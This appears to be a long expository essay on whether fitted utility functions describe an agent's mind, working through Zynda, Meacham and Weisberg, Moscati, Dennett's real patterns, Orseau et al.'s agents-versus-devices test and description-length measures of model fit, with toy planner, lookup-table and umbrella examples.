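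Functionalism invites the objection that mentalism is not a distinct position. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist hypotheses about the mind reduce to hypotheses about which outputs an agent is disposed to give for which inputs. If a preference is whatever leads an agent with given options and beliefs to make a particular choice, then describing someone's preferences may just be describing their policy.

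A functionalist can reply that mental states must also be related to one another in the right way. In the planner, changing the one state that stores the goal changes the route from every cell. An engineer would have to rewrite a huge number of entries to get the same effect from the five-billion-entry table that copies the planner. This reply succeeds, but a mentalist who counts only one of these two programs as having a goal needs evidence from inside the programs, which choices alone don't provide.

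Thoma raises a different problem, about the content of the supposed mental states. Ordinary explanations of behaviour cite broad desires, such as that someone drinks from a mug because they want coffee and think the mug contains it. But preferences in decision theory are between outcomes described in enough detail to include everything that matters to the choice, such as having coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have a separate attitude to each of these outcomes, even when they choose for good reasons.

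Thoma's objection makes it harder to defend a utility function by redescribing outcomes, as an observer might do for the Allais chooser. Each redescription improves the fit but adds another attitude that a mentalist has to find in the person's mind. Thoma suggests that researchers treat the detailed preferences as a record of behaviour and infer the broader desires from their pattern. A fitted utility function would then be evidence about the mind without describing it.

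### Zynda's argument: one set of preferences, two sets of beliefs

Suppose that people do have degrees of belief, and that a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms of a representation theorem such as Savage's. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argues that it doesn't follow that the probabilities in the theorem are the person's degrees of belief, because the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that are not probabilities.

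Let p(s) be the probability that the theorem assigns to each state s, and u(A, s) the utility of act A in that state. Define a new function:

b(s) = 9p(s) + 1

The function b assigns 1 to an impossible event and 10 to a certain one. It isn't a probability, because probabilities can't exceed 1 and because its values don't add the way probabilities do. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities, but the sum of their b values is always 1 more than the b value for one or the other happening.

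An agent with degrees of belief b would choose badly by maximising expected utility in the usual way. But it could maximise another quantity instead:

V(A) = Σ b(s) × u(A, s) − Σ u(A, s)

Substituting for b shows what this comes to:

V(A) = Σ (9p(s) + 1) × u(A, s) − Σ u(A, s)
= 9 × Σ p(s) × u(A, s) + Σ u(A, s) − Σ u(A, s)
= 9 × EU(A)

Multiplying all expected utilities by nine does not change their order, so an agent that maximises V with b has the same preferences as one that maximises expected utility with p.

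We can check this with the walker and the umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6, so b is 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for dry weather. Leaving the umbrella at home scores 6.4 × 0 + 4.6 × 10 = 46, and subtracting the sum of its two utilities gives 46 − 10 = 36. Taking it scores 6.4 × 5 + 4.6 × 5 = 55, and the same subtraction gives 55 − 10 = 45. Both scores are nine times the original expected utilities of 4 and 5, so the walker still takes the umbrella.

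The representation theorem is still true, since its uniqueness claim covers only expected-utility models. But an observer can infer the walker's probabilities from its preferences only by assuming that the walker maximises expected utility, which is what the preferences were supposed to show.

A natural response is that b is simply p on another scale. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also involves multiplying by one number and adding another, and both readings describe the same temperature. In Zynda's version of this response, the only real features of someone's beliefs are those shared by every representation that fits their preferences. On his view, it is a fact that the walker thinks rain more likely than dry weather, but not that the walker thinks it 0.2 more likely.

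The philosophers Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg think that this gives up too much. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that any function that keeps events in the same order of likelihood will fit the preferences, if the decision rule changes to match. One of their examples is

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

with an infinite value for certainty. It turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 into 0, 8 and 98. On the probability scale, the step from 0.5 to 0.9 is more than four times as large as the step from 0.9 to 0.99. On the new scale, it is less than a tenth as large. If only shared features are real, there is no fact about which of the two steps is a bigger change in confidence.

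Yet the size of a gap in confidence seems to affect how people think. As Meacham and Weisberg observe, hardly anyone would need to deliberate before choosing between a bet on 2 + 2 = 4 and a bet on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between a bet on Bush being an alien and a bet on Dick Cheney being one would take longer. The size of the gap helps explain the difference in time. This is a good reason to think the sizes are real, but it relies on deliberation times, which are not part of the preferences the theorem starts from.

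The two decision rules could also be two different mechanisms. If a program computes V step by step and a fault disables the final subtraction, the fault makes no difference in the umbrella example, because the utilities of each act sum to 10. But a walker who gives carrying the umbrella a utility of 4 and thinks the chance of rain is 0.61 should take it, since taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 3.9. Without the subtraction, leaving it scores 45.1 and taking it scores 44, so the faulty program leaves it. A program that computes expected utility directly has no such subtraction, so it cannot fail in this way. An engineer could therefore tell the two programs apart, even though working copies of them would always make the same choices.

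### From being representable to being real

Meacham and Weisberg's main criticism applies even if nobody can construct a rival like b. They note that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it a human teller. Likewise, a theorem that shows how to represent someone as an expected utility maximiser doesn't show that they are one.

Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who starts out as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he goes on acting to keep her safe. The theorem takes only his preferences as input, so it assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, even though these no longer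 describe his state of mind.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that doubting anyone could be in such a condition requires an assumption about how beliefs and desires connect to preferences. The theorem doesn't supply that connection, so it needs a separate defense, either as an empirical claim or as a definition.

The claim that actual people maximise expected utility faces a lot of contrary evidence. People make the Allais choices. Many will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the saving is the same. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the weaker claim, that people approximately maximise expected utility, is interesting only if no equally abstract theory does better, and they cite experiments in which several do. Another fallback is to claim only that the theorem would correctly describe people whose preferences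 did satisfy the axioms, but nobody has studied such people, and they might have come to have those preferences in many ways.

The alternative is to define someone's utilities as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. No experiment can refute this definition, but it implies that people who violate the axioms have no utilities. Anyone who does have them maximises expected utility by definition, so there is no point in advising them to do it.

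This dilemma is a strong argument against inferring people's beliefs and utilities directly from a representation theorem, but it doesn't show that people lack them. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat degrees of belief and utilities as theoretical notions that developed from everyday talk of confidence and desire, and to leave psychologists to find out whether anything in people corresponds to them.

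Whether a fitted utility function is a claim about the mind may depend on what the theory is for. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how people choose, but that advice about how to choose needs the behaviouristic reading, on which utilities only represent preferences. On this reading, someone can follow the advice to maximise expected utility without having any numbers in mind, because their preferences only need to satisfy the axioms.

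Meacham and Weisberg doubt that such advice is worth much. They describe a man named Jones who pours a glass of aged single malt whisky down the sink, although drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. He still satisfies the axioms as long as his preferences match those of some possible maximiser, perhaps a puritanical one. The behaviouristic reading can't explain why Jones has made a mistake by his own standards, since it leaves out the desires he is acting against. Okasha's defence of this reading doesn't support using it to describe an agent's mechanism, because he prefers the mentalistic reading for descriptive purposes.

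### Psychological vocabulary without a psychological process

Behavioural economists built new models to account for choices that expected utility theory gets wrong, and gave them components with psychological names. Advocates often claim that these models describe real mental processes, but Moscati argues that they are as-if models too.

His main behavioural example is *cumulative prospect theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It replaces utility with a "value function" that measures gains and losses from a reference point. It also replaces probabilities with "decision weights", which represent how likely the outcomes seem to the chooser. Suppose a lottery pays $30 with probability 0.2, $20 with probability 0.3 and $10 with probability 0.5. Suppose also that the chooser's weighting function squares probabilities, a simple case that Moscati uses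 for illustration. The model then works as follows:

1. Order the prizes and find the chance of winning at least each amount: 0.2 for $30, 0.5 for $20 and 1 for $10.
2. Square these chances to get 0.04, 0.25 and 1.
3. Subtract each figure from the next to get weights of 0.04 for $30, 0.21 for $20 and 0.75 for $10.
4. Multiply the value of each prize by its weight and add up the results.
5. Repeat for every other lottery, and choose the one with the highest total.

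If the lottery can also produce losses, a second weighting function applies to them, and their probabilities are added up from the worst loss upwards. Moscati thinks people are unlikely to do such demanding calculations, consciously or unconsciously. Cumulative prospect theory may predict their choices better than expected utility theory does, but if he is right, "decision weight" names a term in a formula and need not refer to anything in the chooser's mind.

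Other researchers, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, already regarded prospect theory as an as-if model because it still has people maximising something. They proposed *heuristic* models, in which people follow simple rules and never compute a utility. Moscati examines one of the best known, the priority heuristic, and concludes that its procedure is also too demanding to be what people do. He adds that researchers outside economics often model human decisions with quite different psychological constructs.

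Moscati also shows that the same formula can be paired with different accounts of the decision process. Taken literally, Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century version of expected utility theory says that the chooser starts from the utilities of outcomes and calculates the expected utility of every option. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, read the same way, the chooser consults a ranking of lotteries and picks the one at the top. The utility function is then only the theorist's way of describing the ranking, and plays no part in the decision. Prospect theory also has both versions, so even someone who was sure that one of the formulas was right wouldn't know which process to look for.

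This argument is convincing against the idea that shoppers consciously square cumulative probabilities. It is weaker against the idea that they do so unconsciously, because judging how a ball will rebound might also have seemed too demanding if people didn't do it so well. Only evidence from inside the chooser could settle the question. The argument doesn't apply to machines, since a short program can carry out the five steps exactly. But Moscati's warning about vocabulary does, because calling a variable "value" doesn't make it function as a value.

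Moscati does not think economists should abandon these models. He argues that a supposed mental process can help explain choices even if the theorist does not believe it occurs, and he suggests calling this attitude "as-if mentalism". He limits the claim to current decision theory and allows that future models might describe real processes.

### Interpretivism: having a goal as being predictable

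Daniel Dennett didn't think the beliefs and goals that the intentional stance attributes to a system were fictions. In his 1981 essay "True Believers", he describes how an observer uses the stance to predict behavior. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes.

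The stance is one of several an observer can take. A physicist taking the *physical stance* toward a chess computer could in principle calculate every current in its circuits. A programmer taking the *design stance* could predict its next move from how the software is designed to work. An opponent will usually do better to assume that the machine wants to win and knows the rules. This assumption rules out many bad moves with very little effort, though it doesn't always identify the exact move.

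Dennett's argument for interpretivism can be put like this:

1. Whether the intentional stance reliably predicts a system is an objective fact about the system's behaviour.
2. Once the stance reliably predicts a system, there is no further question of whether it *really* has beliefs and goals or only behaves as if it did.
3. Therefore, any system that the stance reliably predicts has beliefs and goals.

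Dennett's method avoids the empty attributions that McGregor and colleagues constructed, in which the theorist chooses the belief and the goal after seeing the policy. Dennett's observer attributes them beforehand, based on the agent's situation and purpose. A forager that can see food, for example, ought to believe the food is there and has no reason to believe that a wrong step will bring doom. The observer's prediction of what the forager will do next can therefore be wrong.

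One objection is that the second premise makes goals depend on who is watching. Dennett imagines Martians intelligent enough to predict human behaviour from physics alone. They don't need the intentional stance, so it might seem that people would have no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker phones in an order for shares, the Martians can predict each finger movement and each vibration of the vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements and sounds, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who didn't realise this would have overlooked a real pattern, an idea Dennett developed in his later essay "Real Patterns".

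This answers the charge that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. A harder case for interpretivism is the pair of programs with the same policy, the planner and its five-billion-entry lookup table. The intentional stance predicts both equally well, so an interpretivist has to say that both have the goal of reaching the food. Many people will find this hard to accept of the table, which only looks up entries that someone has already worked out.

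Dennett can accept this consequence, because anyone who takes the design stance can still see the difference between the programs. He also thought that when the intentional stance works on a complicated system, researchers have a reason to look inside for states they can interpret as representations. In his view, the successful predictions come first, and finding such states isn't a condition for having beliefs.

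A mentalist and an interpretivist could therefore agree about every entry in the table and every step of the planner's search, and still disagree about whether the table has a goal. The word matters less than what people infer from it. Someone told that a forager has the goal of reaching food may assume they could redirect it by changing one stored location. That would work on the planner but not on the table, and knowing that both have the goal in Dennett's sense isn't enough to tell which program is running.

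## Utility models as short descriptions of behaviour with small errors

Interpretivists judge a claim about an agent's goals by how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. But few models predict real behaviour perfectly, and a detailed enough model can match any past record without helping to predict the next choice. Observers therefore need a way to weigh a model's errors against its complexity. One option is to count the bits needed to write down the agent's behaviour using the model.

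### Counting the bits

Suppose an agent has made 1,000 choices between left and right, and an observer wants to send the record to a colleague who knows what situation the agent faced each time. Sending the choices one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the observer has a model of the agent, the message can instead contain the model and a list of the choices it gets wrong. The colleague runs the model, reverses the wrong predictions and recovers the exact record. The total is the description length:

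description length = bits to state the model + bits to correct its errors

Say a utility model takes 40 bits to state and gets 50 choices wrong. Giving the position of each error would take about 10 bits apiece, or 500 in all, but a better code exploits the fact that errors are rare. If a fraction e of the predictions are wrong, the best code needs an average of

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

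bits per choice. For the utility model, e is 0.05, so H(e) = 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074 = 0.286. Correcting 1,000 choices takes about 286 bits, and the total is 40 + 286 = 326.

Suppose a rival model describes the agent as following a reflex rule, without utilities. The model takes 60 bits to state and gets 40 of the 1,000 choices wrong. H(0.04) = 0.04 × 4.64 + 0.96 × 0.059 = 0.242 bits per choice, so encoding the errors takes 242 bits and the total is 60 + 242 = 302 bits.

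| Description | Bits for the model | Errors | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record | 0 | – | – | 1,000 |
| Utility model | 40 | 50 | 286 | 326 |
| Reflex rule | 60 | 40 | 242 | 302 |

These totals are for a colleague who already knows the error rates. Sending the rates too would add a few bits to each model's total without changing how the models rank.

The reflex rule is the shorter description by 24 bits, but this doesn't show that the agent uses a reflex rule. If the observer had stopped after 100 choices, with the same error rates, the utility model would have taken 40 + 29 = 69 bits and the reflex rule 60 + 24 = 84. The rule takes 20 more bits to state and saves only 0.044 bits per choice, so it becomes the shorter description only after about 450 choices. The agent's internal process need not have changed at that point. Either a planner that sometimes makes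 mistakes or a lookup table could have produced the whole record.

### Real patterns in noisy data

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses the same kind of count to decide whether a pattern is real. His examples are printed frames of 900 dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, making a row of black squares that he calls "bar code". Random noise then changed some of the dots. Copying a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, sending "bar code" and a list of the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

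A pattern can shorten a description even when there is a lot of noise. If a quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, the corrections take about 730 bits, so the bar code description still saves space if it takes fewer than 170 bits to state. If half are wrong, the corrections take all 900 bits, so including the bar code description makes the message longer.

The language for stating models has to be fixed before the choices are observed. Otherwise, an observer could call the agent's whole record "utility function 1" and count that description as one bit long. Dennett rejects a similar shortcut, naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter, because a system of description has to work for every possible frame, and names for all 2⁹⁰⁰ of them would need 900 bits each.

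By Dennett's test, the utility model and the reflex rule both describe real patterns in the agent's choices, since 326 and 302 are far below 1,000. Dennett accepts that both can be real, and gives the example of two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates a lot of noise. Brown uses a complicated pattern that predicts some of what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones does less work and can place more bets, and both get rich. Which pattern to use depends on how much errors cost and how much effort the gambler can spare.

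Predicting a system's behaviour from its apparent goal can take far less work than predicting it from the system's mechanics. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one fixed rule, someone could in principle build a computer that plays chess. Predicting its next move from the rule would mean tracking a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who assumes the computer plays well only has to look for a good chess move, though the prediction may be wrong if the program plays badly or stray debris on the grid breaks the machine.

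Dennett accepts rival patterns even when they disagree about something important. In his example, Jones and Brown attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella, and only Brown predicts that she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can treat his error as noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks that if their records are equally good in the long run, no deeper fact makes one interpretation the true account of Ella's beliefs. But he rejects interpretations that can be saved only by far-fetched excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

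Two accurate models can disagree quite often. If the utility model and the reflex rule are never wrong on the same choice, they disagree on 90 of the 1,000 choices. The rule is right on 50 of these and the utility model on the other 40.

This tolerance is reasonable for someone choosing a way to predict Ella, but it doesn't settle what mechanism produces her behaviour. Another set of Dennett's frames illustrates this. To make them, he scattered black dots most densely around five evenly spaced centres. A program then repeatedly picked a small window at random and gave every dot in it the colour of the majority. The result looks much like bar code, although no step prints ten black dots and then ten white. Dennett argues that it can be rational to describe both sets of frames as bar code, even with good evidence that different processes made them.

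Dennett is arguing against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour also appears, more cleanly, in structures in the brain. The frames support Dennett's point that a clear pattern need not come from a cleaner hidden copy of itself. They also show why an observer can't tell from the pattern whether such a copy exists.

Dennett denies that this leaves beliefs with no causal role. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the colour of the lettering matters much less than whether people can read it. He argues that someone who has found a predictive pattern like this has found a causal power. But changing the sign changes only what people see, and a test that changes only what an agent sees can't show that a utility function helps cause its behaviour, since the planner and the table that copies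 it would both pass.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, express the comparison between descriptions as a probability. A *device* description specifies directly how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. An *agent* description specifies the system's goal and derives the outputs from it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat could be described as either, since "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

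The observer starts with a set of possible devices and a set of possible agents, and gives each member a weight in advance. The device mixture, M_d, is the weighted average of the probabilities that the devices assign to the observed behaviour. The agent mixture, M_g, is the same average for the agents. If the observer initially thinks the two classes equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent given the behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

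Orseau and colleagues try this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the triangle's last move and to whatever is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). This makes 24 combinations with four possible moves each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. The mixture also includes devices that act at random. The first time a combination comes up, the mixture assigns each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move all *n* times the combination has come up, the probability that it does so again is (n + 1)/(n + 4).

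Each agent wants one of the four balloons and knows the map, so the observer can calculate the agent's best moves from every cell. The agents are *epsilon-greedy*, meaning they make one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The mixture gives each balloon a weight of 1/4 and averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

Suppose the triangle is already moving right and takes ten more steps right across empty cells, with the magenta balloon straight ahead and the other three behind. An agent that wants the magenta balloon takes these steps with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages to 1/11. Multiplying by the balloon's weight gives 1/44, and the other goals add almost nothing. The device mixture gives 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13, which is 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.87.

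But the observer would reach the same verdict about a triangle that can only go straight if a balloon happened to be ahead, and would grow more confident with more steps. This happens because the device mixture includes so many erratic devices that steady ones get little prior weight. The verdict depends heavily on which devices and agents the observer starts with. Some dependence is unavoidable, because McGregor and colleagues showed that optimal behaviour alone can't identify agents.

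Orseau and colleagues report a score for each path, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gives it. Lower scores are better. The score is also a code length in *nats* (about 1.44 bits each), so Bayes' rule favours the class that describes the path in fewer bits.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
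| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A difference of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The direct path scores 6.85 nats better when described as an agent's, so the odds are roughly 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The poor route takes 66 steps when 36 would do, but the agent description still scores better, because describing the triangle as reacting to nearby cells explains its route even less well.

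We can also compare the scores with the length of a plain record of the moves, which takes ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per move. The triangle made 100 random moves, so the record takes 138.6 nats. Both mixtures need more than this, so neither captures a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Bayes' rule still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, because the calculation assumes that one of the two mixtures is correct.

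The verdict can also change when the observer allows a new kind of agent. On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns toward a different one. The device mixture scores 64.49 and agents that never change their goal score 92.14. Lower scores are better, so the triangle looks like a device. Agents that can switch goals along the way score 30.30, and if the observer allows them, the triangle looks very much like an agent.

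The method classifies only the triangle's path. These verdicts don't describe a mechanism inside the triangle, because the experimenter could make it follow any sequence of moves. If a person steered it in circles to test the method, the path would still be classified as a device's, even though the person was pursuing a goal.

Orseau and colleagues don't claim otherwise. One of their examples is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network plays well even without AlphaGo's search through possible continuations. They call such a system entirely reactive but say it may still strongly invite the intentional stance. A mechanical description would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

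The short description is useful only to someone who can work out which moves win, and counting bits leaves out the computation this takes. If computing time doesn't count, a device description can include a general-purpose planner, so describing an agent as a device instead of a utility maximiser takes at most the planner's length in extra bits. In the other direction, the wrapper that turns any program into a utility maximiser also adds a fixed number of bits. So with no limit on either class, the shortest descriptions of the two kinds differ in length by at most a constant number of bits, however long the record.

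Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time. They warn that everything may then look like an agent, because agents' planning still carries no penalty. They suggest penalising agents too, for example with a double penalty for every bit of the utility function. This may be sensible, but an observer can't determine the right penalty by observing the system. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

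### Compressing the world instead of the agent

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, 2021) shows that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the state of the world in a suitable code. This result concerns descriptions of the world rather than of the agent's behaviour.

Dividing the umbrella example's utilities of 0, 5 and 10 by five gives 0, 1 and 2 without changing any choice. To build the code, we raise 2 to the power of each rescaled utility, which gives 1, 2 and 4, and divide these by their sum to get probabilities. The best code for an outcome with probability P uses −log₂ P bits.

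| Outcome | Utility | Probability in the code | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0 | 1/7 | 2.81 |
| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| Dry, hands free | 2 | 4/7 | 0.81 |

Each extra unit of utility saves one bit. For any outcome x,

length(x) = log₂ 7 − U(x)

and averaging over the outcomes of an action A gives

expected length(A) = log₂ 7 − EU(A)

Since log₂ 7 is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility always has the shortest expected code. With a 0.6 chance of rain, the expected code length is 0.6 × 2.81 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 2.01 bits for leaving the umbrella at home and 1.81 bits for taking it, so the walker takes it, as before.

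The probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 describe a world that the walker would like, not the walker's beliefs about the weather. Wentworth interprets a utility maximiser as trying to make the actual world resemble such a model. The expected code length is the sum of the *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the actual probabilities are from the code's. These are 0.97 and 1.04 bits for leaving the umbrella, and 0 and 1.81 bits for taking it. Leaving it makes the probabilities more like the code's, but taking it has the shorter expected code length because the outcome is certain. The choice depends on resemblance alone only when every action leaves the same entropy. Wentworth shows that adding variables to the description of the world can make the entropies equal.

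This code has a codeword for each outcome in the world but none for the agent's decision procedure. On the five-by-five grid, suppose each cell's utility is ten minus the number of steps from there to the food. The matching code then takes 9.9 bits to describe a forager in the far corner and 1.9 bits to describe one at the food. The planner and the five-billion-entry table each shorten the description by eight bits when they bring the forager from that corner to the food, although the table is a vastly longer program.

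The number of bits saved doesn't measure how strongly an agent optimises either. In a comment on Wentworth's post, localdeity imagines a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states, of which an agent hates a quarter and likes the rest equally. Getting into the liked states saves only about 0.42 of the 100 bits. The scale is also arbitrary. If we had used powers of 4 instead of 2 for the umbrella, each unit of utility would save two bits, and the walker would make the same choices.

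The derivation also assumes that the sum of the weights is finite. If utility rises with the number of paperclips and that number has no limit, the weights add up to infinity and don't give ordinary probabilities. Wentworth responds by comparing only the differences between code lengths, which remain finite. In another comment, Thomas Kwa says Wentworth's wider project aims to show something much stronger, that systems which steer the world into a small set of states very probably contain a model of the world and a search process. The equivalence with code lengths doesn't prove this stronger claim.

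### Trading errors against flexibility

When observers don't need an exact record of behaviour, they can leave out the corrections and accept some *distortion*. This is the mismatch between what a model predicts and what the agent does, averaged over a stated set of situations:

distortion = Σ q(s) × d(s)

Here q(s) is the weight given to situation s, with weights summing to 1, and d(s) is the size of the model's error in s. For left-or-right choices, d(s) can be 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The utility model with 50 errors then has a distortion of 0.05, and the reflex rule has a distortion of 0.04.

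Adding bits to a model can reduce distortion, but eventually the reduction is too small to justify the extra length. Suppose the five-bit model "always left" gets 300 of the 1,000 choices wrong, and a 200-bit model gets only 20 wrong. Including the bits needed to correct these errors, the totals are 886 and 341 bits, both more than the reflex rule's 302. If the errors are left uncorrected, the choice of model depends on how much they matter. An observer might not think it worth adding 20 bits to cut the distortion from 0.05 to 0.04, just as engineers use Newton's mechanics for most purposes although Einstein's is more accurate.

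A short formula can still be flexible. With a few adjustable numbers, it might fit almost any behaviour, in which case we learn little about the agent from a good fit. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) measures fit and flexibility separately, using experiments in which people stated the sum of money they valued exactly as much as a lottery.

*Completeness* measures fit. It compares a model with a naive rule, which here predicts that people value a lottery at its average payout, and with the best possible prediction:

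completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

The lowest possible error isn't zero, because different people give different answers for the same lottery. Measured by squared error, cumulative prospect theory scored 63.75, against 98.32 for the naive rule and 61.87 for the best possible prediction. Its completeness, the share of the possible improvement over the naive rule that it achieved, was therefore 34.57/36.45, or 0.95.

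*Restrictiveness* measures how badly the model fits randomly generated data. Fudenberg and colleagues generated 100 random sets of answers that obeyed only a few basic rules. For example, a lottery's value had to lie between its two prizes and couldn't fall when the prizes or the chance of the larger one went up. They fitted the model to each set, divided its error by the naive rule's error, and averaged the results. A score of 0 means that the model can fit any such data perfectly, and 1 means that it never does better than the naive rule. Prospect theory scored only 0.29, which means that it removed an average of 71% of the naive rule's error on random data. This makes its 95% on real data much less impressive.

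They then tried versions with fewer adjustable parameters. One parameter controls the curve of the value function, and the other two control the shape and height of the probability weighting function.

| Adjustable parts | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value curve, weighting shape and height | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Value curve, weighting shape | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Weighting shape and height | 0.91 | 0.49 |
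| Value curve only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

One two-parameter version adjusts only the weighting function and treats the value of money as equal to the amount. It fits nearly as well as the full model and could have fitted far fewer patterns, so Fudenberg and colleagues prefer it to the other two-parameter version. Expected utility theory is the most restrictive of the four models, but the form they tested captures little of what people did.

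Restrictiveness and completeness both depend on the setup. Small changes to how the random answers were generated moved prospect theory's restrictiveness between 0.17 and 0.41, and for lotteries with three outcomes it was 0.50. Completeness also uses whichever parameter values turn out to fit the data best. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version that scores the whole spread of predictions a theory makes, so a theory that allows many badly fitting parameter values gets less credit.

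An older measure, from the economist Reinhard Selten, is the fraction of possible data sets that a model can explain exactly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) objects that two models that each allow half of the possible data sets get the same score, even though only one of them may capture a clear regularity. Fudenberg and colleagues add that a model may explain few data sets exactly and still come close to most of them.

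Completeness and restrictiveness can't rank two models when one fits better and the other is more restrictive. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility by returning to description length. He uses a code that doesn't require the observer to state the parameter values separately. Its length is

−log(best fit to the actual data) + log(sum of the best fits to every possible data set)

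The second term is the penalty for flexibility. If an agent makes two left-or-right choices, there are four possible records. A model that allows only "always left" and "always right" fits two of them perfectly and gives the other two zero probability, so its sum is 2 and its penalty is one bit. A model with a setting for every record has a sum of 4 and a penalty of two bits, which is as long as the record itself, so it can never compress the record.

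Cueva tests this on choices simulated from expected utility theory with a curved utility function and from Menahem Yaari's *dual theory*, which values money linearly and reweights the probabilities. Each theory has two adjustable parameters. When expected utility theory had generated the choices, two standard statistical criteria that penalise only the number of parameters picked it 48% of the time, no better than chance. The dual theory often fitted the noise better. Cross-validation, which tests each model on data held back from fitting, picked the right theory 68% of the time, and description length picked it 99% of the time. Description length penalised the dual theory's flexibility by 5.12 nats and expected utility theory's by 1.88.

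This is good evidence that description length can identify the formula behind a set of choices, provided that the right formula is among the candidates. But the formula doesn't identify the mechanism that produced the choices. A program that calculates expected utility and one that uses Zynda's alternative degrees of belief would produce the same simulated choices, and the code would give both the same description length.

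### New situations

A distortion figure applies to the situations over which the observer averaged. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) makes a similar point about completeness, which varies with the lotteries that experimenters choose. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 fresh, randomly drawn choices wrong, its error rate on further choices drawn in the same way will probably be within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%. No such limit applies to new kinds of situations.

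The table-driven forager is an extreme case. While the food is in the top right corner, the utility model fitted to the forager, which includes a preference for sideways steps, predicts every move, so the distortion is 0. If the food is in the top left corner instead, the model is wrong in every cell, and the distortion rises to 1, its maximum. In the left-hand column, the model predicts "up", or "stay" at the food, and the table gives "right". In the middle three columns, the model predicts "left" and the table gives "right". In the right-hand column, the model predicts "left" and the table gives "up", or "stay" in the top right corner.

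More observations of the first kind wouldn't have helped. Whatever a model predicts for situations nobody has seen, some table matches all the observed behaviour and does something else in every new situation. If a fraction f of future situations are new, the only guarantee about overall distortion is

overall distortion ≤ (1 − f) × (distortion in familiar situations) + f

If the model has a distortion of 0.05 in familiar situations and one situation in ten is new, it could be wrong up to 14.5% of the time. A lower figure requires an assumption about how the agent's behaviour carries over from familiar situations to new ones, which is partly an assumption about the agent's mechanism.

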